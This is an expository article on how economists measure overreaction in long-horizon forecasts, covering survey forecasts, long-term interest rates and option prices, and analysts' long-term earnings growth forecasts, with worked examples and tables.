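# Overreaction in long-horizon forecasts and long-term growth expectations

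## What overreaction at long horizons means and how it is measured

Overreaction means changing a forecast by more than the news justifies, so that the forecaster later has to reverse part of the change. Underreaction means changing it by too little, so that further changes in the same direction follow. Economists look for both in surveys that regularly ask professional forecasters, company analysts, managers or households the same questions, because these surveys record what people expected before anyone knew the outcome. They compare the responses with the rational forecast, which is the best possible given the information available and the true process behind the outcomes.

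Whether forecasters underreact or overreact depends a good deal on how far ahead they are looking. Stock analysts tend to update their forecasts of near-term profits too slowly. In *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2019) found that analysts are on average too pessimistic about the future profits of highly profitable firms, as one would expect if they were slow to update. But analysts seem to overreact when they forecast earnings growth over several years, a contrast that Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) highlighted in *Overreaction in Expectations*. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) report a similar reversal in economic forecasts for 89 countries, which move too little for the current year and too much from two years ahead onwards.

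This is odder than it sounds, because distant forecasts ought to move less than near ones, and we can work out how much less with a little algebra.

### A series that returns to its average

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date or period it is about. Take some quantity, say a country's growth rate, that wanders above and below an average and keeps coming back. The level to which it tends to return is its long-run mean. Write x(t) for the deviation from that mean in period t, and suppose that

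x(t+1) = ρ · x(t) + shock.

The persistence of the series, ρ, is the share of a deviation from the mean that remains one period later. The shock is unpredictable and averages zero. If ρ = 0, today's value does not help predict tomorrow's, and if ρ = 1, every shock is permanent and the series has no mean to return to.

Applying the rule twice gives x(t+2) = ρ² · x(t), plus two shocks that nobody can foresee and whose expected value is zero. Applying it h times gives the rational forecast h periods ahead:

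rational forecast of x(t+h) = ρ^h · x(t).

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the series is 10 points above its mean today. The rational forecast is 6 points above the mean for the next period, 3.6 for the one after, 0.8 at five periods and 0.06 at ten. Doubling today's deviation to 20 would raise the ten-period forecast to 0.12 points above the mean. For practical purposes, the right forecast ten periods ahead is the long-run mean, whatever today's value.

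The justified forecast depends heavily on ρ. At a persistence of 0.95, the same deviation of 10 would justify a ten-period forecast of about 6, a hundred times as much. Anyone who calls a jump in a long-range forecast an overreaction is therefore also making a claim about how quickly the series returns to its mean, which is hard to know for real economies and companies.

A forecast revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same outcome. A rational forecaster revises only in response to a surprise. If the deviation from the mean was 10 last period and is 6 now, a forecaster who knows that ρ is 0.6 expected this and should leave all later forecasts unchanged. When there is a surprise, a rational forecaster revises the h-period forecast by ρ^h times the latest shock, so a shock of 10 to a series at its mean justifies revisions of 6, 0.8 and 0.06 at one, five and ten periods.

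### Three measures

Most survey work relies on a test that Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015 for average forecasts, and that Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied to individual forecasters as well. It uses the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast, in that order, so that an over-optimistic forecast has a negative error. The researcher collects many pairs of errors and revisions and fits the line

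error = constant + b · revision.

The coefficient b is the error-on-revision slope. Forecasters know their own revisions when they make them. If those revisions helped predict the coming error, a rational forecaster would already have used that information, so b should be zero for rational forecasts.

Suppose the shock of 10 has just arrived and justifies raising the next-period forecast by 6. A forecaster who raises it by 9 will on average see an outcome of 6 and an error of −3, which makes the slope −3/9, or −0.33. One who raises it by only 4 will see an average error of +2 and a slope of +0.5. A negative slope therefore suggests overreaction, and a positive slope suggests underreaction. Steady optimism does not affect the slope. If a forecaster is always two points too high, the constant absorbs the error and the slope stays at zero.

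Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, put a second variable into the regression, the level of the forecast at the previous survey date:

error = constant + b₁ · revision + b₂ · earlier forecast.

A negative b₂ means that unusually high forecasts tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low, which Halperin and Mazlish call over-extremity. For example, suppose a country's long-run mean growth is 2%, and growth averages 2.2% when the forecast made five years earlier was 3%, and 1.8% when it was 1%. Growth then differs from its mean by only a fifth as much as the forecasts do, on average. The average errors are −0.8 and +0.8 percentage points, so the slope of errors on the forecast level is −0.8.

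In the model of that 2024 paper, a forecast that was already high last year also predicts disappointment, because excess optimism fades only gradually and the forecast probably still contains some exaggeration of earlier good news. Within the model, b₁ is negative exactly when people overreact to news. Overreaction also makes b₂ negative, but over-extremity alone is weaker evidence of overreaction because it can have other causes.

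In fact it can sit alongside underreaction. Take forecasters with b₁ = +0.5 and b₂ = −0.25. They respond too timidly to fresh news, yet they also expect whatever is already unusual to stay unusual for too long. Measured in points above a normal level, their record would look like this:

| Earlier forecast | Revision | New forecast | Average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
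| 0 | +2 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

With no news, the high forecast of 4 is one point too high. When people start from a normal forecast, good news that justifies a rise of 3 produces a rise of only 2. If they are already optimistic, good news makes the two errors cancel, so the forecast looks perfect, while bad news makes the errors add up. A regression on revisions alone, or on forecast levels alone, could easily confuse the two, which is one reason Halperin and Mazlish estimate both slopes together. They found this combination in forecasts for the current year. In *Asymmetric Attention*, Kohlhas and Walther (2021) documented a similar combination among households, firms and professional forecasters, who extrapolate from recent events but underreact to new information. They argue that people with limited attention focus more on variables that rise and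 fall with the business cycle.

The remaining measure, implied persistence, is the persistence that would make people's forecasts correct. The researcher estimates it by regressing forecasts on the latest observation, without using forecast errors or revisions. If the true persistence ρ is 0.6, the latest deviation from the mean is 10 and people forecast a deviation of 8.5 for the next period, their implied persistence is 0.85. Afrouzi and colleagues obtained this figure from experimental participants who forecast a series with a ρ of 0.6. For forecasts h periods ahead, the benchmark for the slope is ρ^h. If the same people forecast a deviation of 3 five periods ahead, the slope is 0.3, while the correct slope is about 0.08. Taking the fifth root of 0.3 gives an implied persistence of 0.79 per period.

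This measure is the cleanest, but it is mostly unusable outside the laboratory because the researcher must know the true process and forecasters must have no information except past values of the series. An analyst who has just read about a new drug trial, for example, has good reason to expect growth that could not be predicted from past earnings. The error-on-revision slope is popular because it needs only two successive forecasts and an outcome, but Afrouzi and colleagues list several weaknesses. Its size depends on the previous forecast as well as on the response to news. Random noise in forecasts can make it negative even without bias. It also becomes very imprecise when sensible forecasters would hardly revise at all, because there is then almost no variation in revisions to regress on. In their simulations, the margin of error became very wide once persistence fell below 0.5.

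That last weakness matters at long horizons because the justified revision is ρ^h times the shock. A ten-period forecast of a series with ρ = 0.6 should respond to news about as little as a one-period forecast of a series with ρ = 0.006. If forecasters were close to rational, the long-horizon slope would therefore be the hardest to estimate.

### Excess in points and excess as a multiple

"More overreaction at long horizons" can mean that forecasts overshoot by a larger absolute amount or by a larger multiple of the justified change. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Afrouzi and colleagues define both. Their absolute measure is the slope of people's forecasts on the latest observation minus the justified slope, ρ^h. Their relative measure is the forecast slope divided by ρ^h.

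Three imaginary forecasters see a shock of 10 hit a series that had been at its mean and has persistence ρ = 0.6. Ana knows the process but raises every forecast by 1.5 times the correct amount. Ben thinks ρ is 0.8. Carla has ρ right, but the shock persuades her that the long-run mean has risen by 3 points.

| | 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational forecast | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
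| Ana's forecast | 9.0 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| her excess | 3.0 points, 1.5 times | 0.4 points, 1.5 times | 0.03 points, 1.5 times |
| Ben's forecast | 8.0 | 3.3 | 1.07 |
| his excess | 2.0 points, 1.3 times | 2.5 points, 4.2 times | 1.0 point, 18 times |
| Carla's forecast | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.04 |
| her excess | 1.2 points, 1.2 times | 2.8 points, 4.6 times | 3.0 points, 50 times |

("Times" gives the forecast as a multiple of the rational one.)

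Ana's relative excess is the same at every horizon, and her excess in points shrinks toward zero as the horizon lengthens. Carla overreacts more at longer horizons by both measures. She misjudges the level where the series will settle, and the further ahead she looks, the more her forecast depends on that level and the less it depends on today's deviation.

The three measures give different results for Ben. His excess in points rises to about 3 at three periods and then shrinks toward zero, because even at a persistence of 0.8 a deviation eventually vanishes. As a multiple, his excess grows without limit. His implied persistence per period is 0.8 at every horizon. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that overreaction would dissipate at long horizons if people merely had the wrong ρ, which is true of the gap in points but not of the ratio.

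The error-on-revision slope, like the multiple, measures the relative size of an overreaction, not its size in points. For forecasters whose previous forecast was correct, the slope equals one divided by the multiple, minus one. Ana's slope is −0.33 at every horizon. Ben's falls from −0.25 at one period to −0.94 at ten, and Carla's from −0.17 to −0.98. A slope close to −1 means that nearly all of the revision was unwarranted, but it doesn't show whether the revision was three points or three hundredths of a point. Because the justified change at ten periods is so close to zero, almost any revision produces a large multiple. Someone setting a budget or pricing a bond will usually care more about the size in points.

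Halperin and Mazlish measure revisions and errors in standard deviations for each country, variable and horizon, so that inflation in a country like Venezuela does not dominate the results over inflation in a country like Switzerland. A slope of −0.2 in their data means that a revision one standard deviation above average goes with a forecast that ends up 0.2 standard deviations too high. This makes the 89 countries comparable, but a standard deviation at ten years may not be the same number of points as a standard deviation at one year. A steeper standardised slope therefore does not necessarily mean a bigger miss in points, or a bigger multiple.

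### Individual forecasters and their average

Much of the evidence concerns consensus forecasts, the average or median of many people's forecasts, which can show quite a different pattern from the individual forecasts. In the 2020 paper, Bordalo and colleagues computed the error-on-revision slope for both consensus and individual forecasts, using 22 series from two American surveys of professional forecasters at a horizon of about a year. The consensus slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, suggesting underreaction, but the slope for pooled individual forecasts was negative in 14. For nominal GDP, the size of the economy at current prices, the slope was +0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals.

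Their explanation is that forecasters see different pieces of information, and each can respond only to their own. Suppose all the available information, pooled, would justify raising the forecast by 10 points. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to that 10 plus a private error, which may be large. Because the signals are so unreliable, suppose the rational response is to revise by 40% of the signal, but forecasters revise by 60%. Individually they overreact, with a slope of −0.33, because a third of each revision was unwarranted. Across many forecasters the private errors cancel, so the average signal is 10 and the consensus rises by 6. It should have risen by 10, but nobody has responded to anyone else's information. The consensus therefore appears to underreact, with a slope of +0.67.

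The pattern has exceptions. Individual forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates underreacted, and the consensus forecast for federal government consumption overreacted. Pooling individual forecasts also biases the slope upwards, because habitual optimists keep receiving news that is worse than they expected and keep making negative errors. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for such lasting differences between forecasters, the number of series with a negative slope rose from 14 to 16.

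A positive consensus slope at short horizons may arise only because information is scattered among forecasters, even if each of them is rational or overreacts. A negative consensus slope at long horizons is harder to explain this way, because scattered information makes the slope more positive. Halperin and Mazlish had only the average and spread of the forecasts in each survey, which they call an important limitation. It casts more doubt on their finding of short-run underreaction than on their finding of long-run overreaction. Still, averaging cannot account for all of the short-run sluggishness, since Bouchaud and colleagues also found it in individual analysts' forecasts.

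## Long-term interest rates and other long-dated prices, 1979 to 2021

Financial prices contain forecasts, and well before economists had good surveys to check them against, they suspected that the long-range ones moved too much. Someone saving for ten years can buy a ten-year government bond, or buy a one-year bond and replace it every year. If investors cared only about their average return, they would trade until the ten-year yield (the annual return from holding the bond until it repays) equaled the average of the one-year rates they expected over the decade. According to the expectations hypothesis, long-term rates equal this average plus a constant extra return for holding the longer bond.

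This limits how far long rates can move. Suppose the one-year rate has a yearly persistence of ρ and now stands one percentage point above its long-run mean. With rational forecasts for each of the ten years, the ten-year yield should be higher by

(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ⁹) / 10.

That comes to 0.25 points if ρ is 0.6, 0.45 if it is 0.8, and 0.80 if it is 0.95. The long yield should move less than the short rate, and much less if short rates return to normal quickly.

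In 1979 Robert Shiller found that long-term rates varied more than expected short rates could justify under the expectations hypothesis. His test assumed that the term premium, the extra return on long bonds, never changes. But long bonds lose value when rates rise, and investors may want more compensation for that risk in some years than in others. If so, long yields can swing widely without any forecasting mistake. In 1984 Mankiw and Summers decisively rejected the expectations hypothesis in *Do Long-Term Interest Rates Overreact to Short-Term Interest Rates?*, but concluded that long rates did not overreact. They attributed most of the variation in the gap between long and short rates to changing premiums.

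The same argument applies to options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell at a set price. An option is worth more when prices are likely to swing widely, so traders can calculate from its price the volatility that would justify it, called the implied volatility. Stock market volatility tends to subside after a jump, so when the implied volatility of a short-maturity option rises by 1%, that of a longer one should rise by less. Stein (1989), in *Overreactions in the Options Market*, found that the implied volatility of longer options on the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, responded more strongly than this mean reversion justified.

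The premium is a problem here too, because investors pay extra for the protection options give against turmoil, and this makes option prices behave as if volatility subsided more slowly than it does. Lehnert, Lin and Martelin argued that this could explain Stein's result, since he had estimated the speed of mean reversion from the actual history of volatility. They expected the apparent overreaction to be largest when investors were most averse to risk, and it was much stronger during market upsets. This weakens Stein's case, although frightened investors may also be worse forecasters, so the timing doesn't really separate the two explanations. Poteshman (2001), in *Underreaction, overreaction, and increasing misreaction to information in the options market*, found that option traders underreacted to a single day's change in stock market variance, the square of volatility, but overreacted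 to periods in which most daily changes went the same way.

### Checking long prices against short ones

Shiller and Stein judged long-maturity prices against the past behavior of interest rates or volatility. Giglio and Kelly (2016), in *Excess Volatility*, judged them against short-maturity prices. Suppose each contract in a set pays the value of some quantity x on a different future date. If x has a single persistence ρ, and everything is measured as a deviation from its average, today's price for the contract that pays n periods ahead should be ρⁿ · x.

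A regression of the two-period price on the one-period price gives ρ, which determines how much every other price should move. If the two-period price moves by 0.8 for each point that the one-period price moves, the ten-period price should move by 0.8⁹, or 0.13. If it moves by 0.20 instead, it moves about 1.5 times as much as the short prices imply. Giglio and Kelly report the square of this multiple, here 2.2, as a variance ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the long price moves exactly as much as the short prices imply.

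The prices of long and short contracts have to be consistent because a ten-period contract becomes a nine-period contract next period. Allowing for risk, its price today should equal the price investors expect it to have then, and the same holds in each later period until it matures. If the long contract's price regularly jumps too far, a trader can sell it after a jump, buy short contracts as a hedge and expect to make money.

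Estimating ρ from prices also answers most of the objection about premiums. The discount rate is the return that investors demand for holding an asset, and when it changes, the price changes even if the expected payment does not. But a change in investors' fear of turmoil affects short contracts too, so the speed at which the fear fades can be estimated from short-maturity prices. Fear and turmoil may fade at different speeds, so Giglio and Kelly allow several factors, each with its own persistence. In most markets they used enough factors to account for 99% of price movements. The method therefore covers any change in discount rates that fades in this regular way, including those in many standard models, but not every conceivable change.

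They found excess movement in nearly every market they examined. These are some of their results at the longest maturities:

| Market | Maturity | Variance ratio | Movement as a multiple of what short prices allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds | 15 years | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Gold futures | 2 years | 1.53 | 1.2 |
| Crude oil futures | 2 years | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| S&P 500 variance swaps | 2 years | 2.15 | 1.5 |
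| Pound–dollar options | 2 years | 3.34 | 1.8 |
| US inflation swaps | 30 years | 6.10 | 2.5 |
| Insurance against default by Brazil | 30 years | 17.62 | 4.2 |

(Futures fix a price now for a later purchase. Variance swaps pay out according to how much the stock market fluctuates, and inflation swaps according to inflation.)

The exceptions were options on the Nasdaq stock index and insurance against default by JPMorgan, whose ratios did not differ reliably from 1.

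Giglio and Kelly also tested possible explanations for the excess. Adding a third factor to the model of variance swaps left the ratio at 2.16. Simulated series that reverted to their mean unusually slowly could produce high ratios, but adding one or two factors brought those ratios back to about 1, which did not happen with real prices. Simulations with non-linear mean reversion gave much smaller ratios than the real markets. A strategy of selling two-year variance swaps when they looked expensive relative to short ones, and buying them when they looked cheap, would have earned a Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation) of about 1.2, which is high. Giglio and Kelly concede that the profits could still be a reward for some risk that the model leaves out. In the 2016 working paper they called the excess "irreconcilable" with standard models, but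 in the published version Giglio and Kelly (2018) wrote "difficult to reconcile", which seems about right.

The test misses overreaction when prices at different maturities are consistent with each other. Ben thinks persistence is 0.8 when it is 0.6, so after a shock of 10 he would price the contracts at 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, each 0.8 times the one before. His variance ratio is 1, even though he overreacts at every maturity. Ana, who exaggerates every forecast by half, would also pass. If mistaken beliefs are behind a ratio above 1, investors must be exaggerating by a larger multiple at long maturities than their short-maturity prices imply. Giglio and Kelly saw this directly when they re-estimated persistence at successive points along the variance swap curve. Their estimate rose with maturity, as though investors thought shocks lasted longer when they valued a longer contract.

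So the low ratio for Treasury bonds doesn't rule out overreaction by bond investors, because they could all be making Ben's mistake. A test like Shiller's could detect that mistake but couldn't easily distinguish it from a change in the premium.

### Forecasts of short and long yields

Survey forecasts offer a way around the premium, and the bond market has an unusually rich set of them. The Blue Chip survey asks leading financial institutions each month to forecast Treasury yields. d'Arienzo (2020), in *Maturity Increasing Over-reaction and Bond Market Puzzles*, used its forecasts for six maturities, which begin in 1984 for one, two, five and ten years, in 2000 for 30 years, and in 2004 for 20 years. He dropped forecasters who had taken part for less than five years and the top and bottom 1% of forecasts, then estimated the error-on-revision slope separately for each maturity.

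The slope was negative throughout, and more strongly so for 20- and 30-year yields than for shorter ones. Most forecasters overreacted. The least accurate quarter overreacted heavily, but the slope for the most accurate quarter was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The median forecast, however, underreacted at every maturity. Bordalo and colleagues found the same difference between individual forecasts and their average in other economic forecasts.

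These slopes are only indirect evidence about forecast horizon, because all the forecasts concern the next quarter, between two and six months away. The slopes differ in the maturity of the bond, and a forecaster who predicts the 30-year yield is predicting what that yield will be a few months from now. Long yields do depend on expectations about the distant future, but d'Arienzo's forecasters never had to predict interest rates decades ahead.

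To check whether investors share the forecasters' bias, d'Arienzo applied a method by the economist Stephen Ross that tries to remove compensation for risk from bond prices, leaving only investors' beliefs. The recovered beliefs underreacted at short maturities and overreacted at long ones. Their correlation with the survey forecasts was about 80%, but the correlation between revisions, which the test for overreaction uses, was only about 30%. The method also relies on the disputed assumption that shocks do not permanently change how investors value future money. He argues that if this assumption is false, it could distort the recovered beliefs but could not create a difference between maturities.

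He then built a model in which investors exaggerate news more when the outcome is more uncertain, and a single parameter controls the strength of the exaggeration. When he set that parameter to match the errors in the recovered beliefs, the model reproduced about 80% of the excess volatility of long yields and about 40% of their excess sensitivity to short rates. This is a decent result for one parameter, though the excess volatility in Treasury bonds is modest by Giglio and Kelly's measure.

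d'Arienzo's evidence from bond returns is less convincing. He used revisions of the median yield forecast to predict how much more a bond would earn over the next year than the one-year rate. The slopes were −3.5 for two-year bonds, −10.5 for five-year, −13.6 for ten-year and −18.0 for 30-year bonds. He takes the larger slopes at longer maturities as support for his theory that exaggerated yields make a bond too cheap when the investor sells it. But a given change in yield moves a bond's price roughly in proportion to the years it has left at the time of sale. Divided by those years, the slopes are −3.5, −2.6, −1.5 and −0.6, so they shrink with maturity. The ten-year estimate is also imprecise, and the 30-year one is so imprecise that it could easily be zero.

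Low returns after upward revisions are also hard to explain by overreaction. If yields had risen too far, one would expect them to fall back and give bondholders a high return. The low returns would make more sense if the market underreacted, as the median forecaster did.

Wang (2019), in *Under- and Overreaction in Yield Curve Expectations*, reports underreaction in forecasts of short-term rates and overreaction in forecasts of long-term ones. A long yield combines expected short rates with a term premium, which is less persistent than the short rate. Wang argues that forecasters have too little attention to study each series properly, so their estimate of its persistence drifts toward the average of related series. This explanation does not depend on how far ahead they are forecasting.

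Suppose, for illustration, that the short rate has a persistence of 0.95 and the premium 0.70. The average is 0.825, so forecasters who move each estimate halfway to the average use 0.89 and 0.76. They expect a rise in the short rate to fade sooner than it will and a rise in the premium to last longer than it will. Because the premium accounts for more of the movement in long yields than the short rate does, their forecasts of long yields overreact.

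After a one-point rise in the short rate, these forecasters would expect it to be 0.3 points above its mean in ten years, while the justified forecast is about 0.6 points above. Wang's account therefore implies that people who overreact when they forecast long yields would underreact when they forecast the short rate, and that this underreaction, as a share of the justified change, would grow with the forecast horizon. Surveys of next-quarter yields cannot test this.

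Valente, Vasudevan and Wu, in *The Role of Beliefs in Asset Prices*, matched survey forecasts of interest rates to movements in exchange rates. In their model, people overreact because they overestimate how persistent interest rates are. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's finding that forecasters underestimate the persistence of the short rate. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Boeck and Feldkircher, in *The Impact of Monetary Policy on Yield Curve Expectations*, found that after a surprise from the central bank, forecasts of American yields first underreact, mostly within five months, and then overreact.

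### Demand for bonds as a rival explanation

Long yields may move too much for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. Hanson, Lucca and Wright (2020), in *Rate-Amplifying Investor Demand and the Excess Sensitivity of Long-Term Interest Rates*, regressed changes in the ten-year Treasury yield on changes in the one-year yield. From 1971 to 1999, the slope was 0.56 for daily changes and nearly the same for 12-month changes. From 2000 to 2019, it was 0.87 for daily changes and 0.23 for 12-month changes. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom showed a similar pattern.

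Under the expectations hypothesis, the formula at the start of this section converts a slope of 0.56 into a yearly persistence of about 0.86. It gives about 0.97 for the daily slope after 2000 and about 0.57 for the 12-month slope, so no single persistence fits both. A constant tendency to exaggerate doesn't explain the difference, because it would raise both slopes alike. d'Arienzo acknowledges that his main model predicts the same slope whatever the interval, and suggests that a version in which people compare news with their earlier predictions might fit the data better.

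After 2000, long yields jumped with short rates and then came part of the way back. When the one-year yield rose by one percentage point in a month, the ten-year yield rose by 0.66 points and then tended to fall by 0.36 points over the following six months. Hanson and colleagues found no such reversal before 2000. They think investors were then revising their views of long-run inflation, which was not well anchored, so the large movements in long yields may have been justified.

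After 2000, most of the daily response was in real yields, which exclude compensation for inflation. Few economists believe that expected real interest rates a decade away change much from one day to the next. Hanson and colleagues therefore attribute the excess response to the term premium, and explain it by shifts in supply and demand. When short rates rise, some investors want fewer long bonds, or more long-term debt comes onto the market. Specialised traders have to buy the surplus bonds, and they want a higher return for holding them. Other investors are slow to move money in, so the yield overshoots and then gradually falls back.

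Hanson and colleagues examine three possible sources of these shifts. First, many American homeowners can repay a mortgage early and take out a cheaper one when rates fall. When rates rise, fewer do, so the investors who hold the mortgages are repaid later than they had planned, which increases the amount of long-term debt investors must hold. Second, some investors may expect a recent rise in short rates to continue, and so avoid long bonds. Third, others may buy long bonds for their higher income when short rates fall, and sell them when short rates recover. The researchers found evidence for the first two and less for the third, but caution that it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

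The second of these is a forecasting bias, and Hanson and colleagues cite d'Arienzo, as well as Giglio and Kelly, in support of it. The disagreement is therefore only about how much of the excess comes from mistaken beliefs and how much would remain if everyone forecast correctly but mortgage holders still had to rebalance.

Prices alone cannot show why a long-term yield moved. The ten-year yield might jump by half a point because investors expect higher short rates for a decade, because they want a larger premium, or because mortgage holders are selling. To separate these causes, researchers can survey people about the short rates they expect. If their long-range forecasts rise with the yield and they later reverse the increase, their beliefs overreacted. If the forecasts hardly move, the yield must have risen because of the premium, at least for the people who answered.

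Questions about future yields, like those d'Arienzo used, are less decisive. A forecaster who doesn't realise that a wave of mortgage-related selling will soon pass will appear to overreact to news about interest rates. That error is real and predictable, but it concerns the bond market over the next few months and reveals little about how people imagine the distant future.

Surveys also don't show whose beliefs move prices. The most accurate quarter of the forecasters d'Arienzo studied showed no detectable bias, and the beliefs he inferred from bond prices were slightly closer to theirs. If people like them managed most of the money, overreaction could be common among survey respondents but barely show up in prices.

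## Analysts' long-term growth forecasts for individual companies, 1990 to 2019

Stock analysts regularly forecast several years ahead, whereas the bond forecasters in the Blue Chip survey looked only a few months ahead. Each analyst, usually at a bank or brokerage firm, follows a group of companies and forecasts their earnings per share (EPS), the profit attributable to one share. Most of these forecasts are for the current or next year, but analysts also publish a single growth rate for the longer run, the long-term growth (LTG) forecast. The Institutional Brokers Estimate System (IBES) has gathered LTG forecasts since December 1981. By its definition, LTG is the yearly rate at which analysts expect operating earnings to grow during one complete business cycle, which takes about three to five years.

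Hardly anyone holds analysts accountable for their long-term growth (LTG) forecasts. Investors can check an annual earnings forecast as soon as the company announces its earnings, but there is no set date for checking an LTG forecast because the business cycle it covers has no fixed end. Many analysts will have left the profession by the time the cycle ends, since Hong and Kubik (2003) put the average analyst's career at about four years. Ham, Kaplan and Lemayian, in *Rationalizing forecast inefficiency*, argue that analysts have the most reason to be accurate just before an announcement, when people will remember the forecast, and more reason to be optimistic at long horizons.

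### Forecasts that are too extreme

Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler became interested in analysts because they had found in 1985 that stocks that had lost the most over three to five years tended to do unusually well afterwards. As they recount in *Do Analysts Overreact?* (2002), they suspected that investors had been too pessimistic about these companies' earnings, because people give too much weight to recent news and too little to long-term averages.

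In 1990 they checked whether professionals made the same mistake. They took the forecasts that analysts made each April, calculated how far each one was from the previous year's actual earnings, and fitted the line

actual change = constant + b · forecast change.

Forecasts of large changes are right on average if b, the slope of actual earnings changes on forecast changes, is 1. If b is 0.6, each extra dollar of forecast growth comes with only 60 cents of actual growth, on average. *Earnings Forecasts and Share Price Reversals* (De Bondt, 1992) reports that De Bondt and Thaler found forecasts of both one-year and two-year changes to be too extreme. They also argued that forecasts become more excessive as the horizon lengthens, because distant earnings are more uncertain.

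Their regression is better evidence that forecasts were too extreme than that analysts overreacted to news. It compares the forecast with last year's earnings, so it doesn't show whether analysts had recently revised their forecasts, or why. Past earnings and stock price trends explained only a small part of the variation in forecasts, and De Bondt concedes that the source of the bias is difficult to pinpoint.

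If investors share these exaggerated expectations, stocks with low expected growth should outperform those with high expected growth. De Bondt sorted companies by the growth that analysts expected over one, two and five years, and followed the stocks for 21 months. Those with low expected growth did better, and the difference appeared to increase with the forecast horizon. But he had only three years of five-year forecasts, from 1982 to 1984, so the evidence for comparing horizons is limited.

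In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996), Rafael La Porta ranked companies each year by analysts' average long-term growth forecast, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared the returns of the top and bottom groups over the following year. From 1982 to 1991, the stocks with the lowest forecasts returned on average 20 percentage points a year more than those with the highest. La Porta concluded that analysts, and investors who think like them, were too optimistic about companies with fast-growing earnings and too pessimistic about those in decline.

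### How fast companies really grow

A forecast of 40% growth a year can be reasonable, since some companies do grow that fast. Whether analysts can reasonably make many such forecasts depends on how well anyone can identify these companies in advance. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) examined this for American companies from 1951 to 1998.

If growth were a matter of luck, each company would have a one in two chance of beating the median in any year, and about 3.1% would beat it five years in a row. Among companies that survived for five years, 3.0% did so in earnings growth. Sales growth was more persistent, with 6.3% beating the median every year, but this persistence hardly carried over to profits. Among companies whose earnings growth had beaten the median three years in a row, 12.5% did it again over the next three, exactly the share expected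 by chance.

Actual growth rates still varied widely. About a tenth of companies grew by more than 18% a year for ten years, counting reinvested dividends. But when growth is nearly unpredictable, the best forecast for almost every company is close to the average, so good forecasts vary much less than outcomes, and extreme long-term growth forecasts should be rare. At the end of 1999, a tenth of companies had five-year forecasts of 40% or more a year, and another tenth had forecasts of 8.9% or less.

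Stock prices implied similar confidence. Chan and colleagues considered a stock that costs 100 times its expected annual earnings. If that multiple falls to 20 over ten years, earnings must grow 29.2% a year to give investors a 10% annual return. Historically, only about one company in twenty had grown that fast, yet stocks this expensive made up about 12% of the market's value at the end of 1999.

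They then sorted companies into five groups by LTG and followed them. These are the median figures for 1982 to 1998, in percent a year:

| | Lowest LTG | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest LTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTG forecast | 6.0 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 22.4 |
| Earnings growth in the first year | 5.1 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Earnings growth over three years | 3.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
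| Earnings growth over five years | 2.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

The long-term growth forecasts would have been quite good as forecasts for the next year. Analysts expected a gap in growth of 16.4 points between the top and bottom groups, and the actual gap in the first year was 13.2. Over five years it was only 7.5, less than half of what they expected. Analysts could tell which companies were about to do well, but they expected the difference to last much longer than it did.

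Even the 7.5-point gap probably overstates the analysts' forecasting ability. Companies that pay out most of their profits as dividends have less to invest, so their earnings per share grow more slowly. The typical company in the lowest group had a dividend yield of 6.0%, against 0.1% in the highest, so much of the gap was predictable from dividends alone. The medians also leave out companies that disappeared or started with losses, which were especially common in the highest group. When Chan and colleagues included these companies by treating each group as a single portfolio, the five-year gap fell to 3.3 points.

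### Before and after the high forecasts

Forecasts could be too extreme without any reaction to news, for example if some analysts had a fixed and mistaken view of which companies are special. Connecting the errors with news requires looking at what happened before the forecasts became extreme. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) followed companies for the three years before and the three years after that point.

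"Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns" repeats La Porta's sort for each December from 1981 to 2015. The average long-term growth (LTG) forecast was 4% in the lowest tenth of companies and 38% in the highest. Over the following year, the low-LTG stocks returned 15% and the high-LTG stocks 3%. This 12-point gap is smaller than La Porta's but still large. Because returns vary so much from year to year, it is only a little over two standard errors from zero.

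In the three years before the sort, earnings per share rose 56% at the high-LTG companies and fell 8% at the low-LTG companies. Analysts had raised their forecasts for the first group and cut them for the second. Afterwards, earnings growth slowed in the first group and recovered in the second, and analysts narrowed the gap between their forecasts for the two groups. They made the steepest cuts to their high-LTG forecasts in the first year.

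High-LTG companies grew only slightly faster than the rest. Among companies with positive earnings at both ends of a five-year period, the high-LTG group grew by an average of 11% a year, compared with 8% for all other companies. Analysts had forecast 39% for the high-LTG group. Bordalo and colleagues report that the group's average EPS rose from $0.16 to $0.21 over three years, when the forecasts implied $0.70. The $0.70 figure seems high, since steady growth of 38% a year would have produced only about $0.42, but actual EPS was far below both.

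Investors seem to have been surprised as well. Bordalo and colleagues added up each stock's returns on the three days around every quarterly earnings announcement. High-LTG stocks did well on those days in the years before they were sorted by LTG and poorly afterwards, especially in the first year. Investors who knew that analysts were exaggerating would have had no reason to be disappointed by ordinary results.

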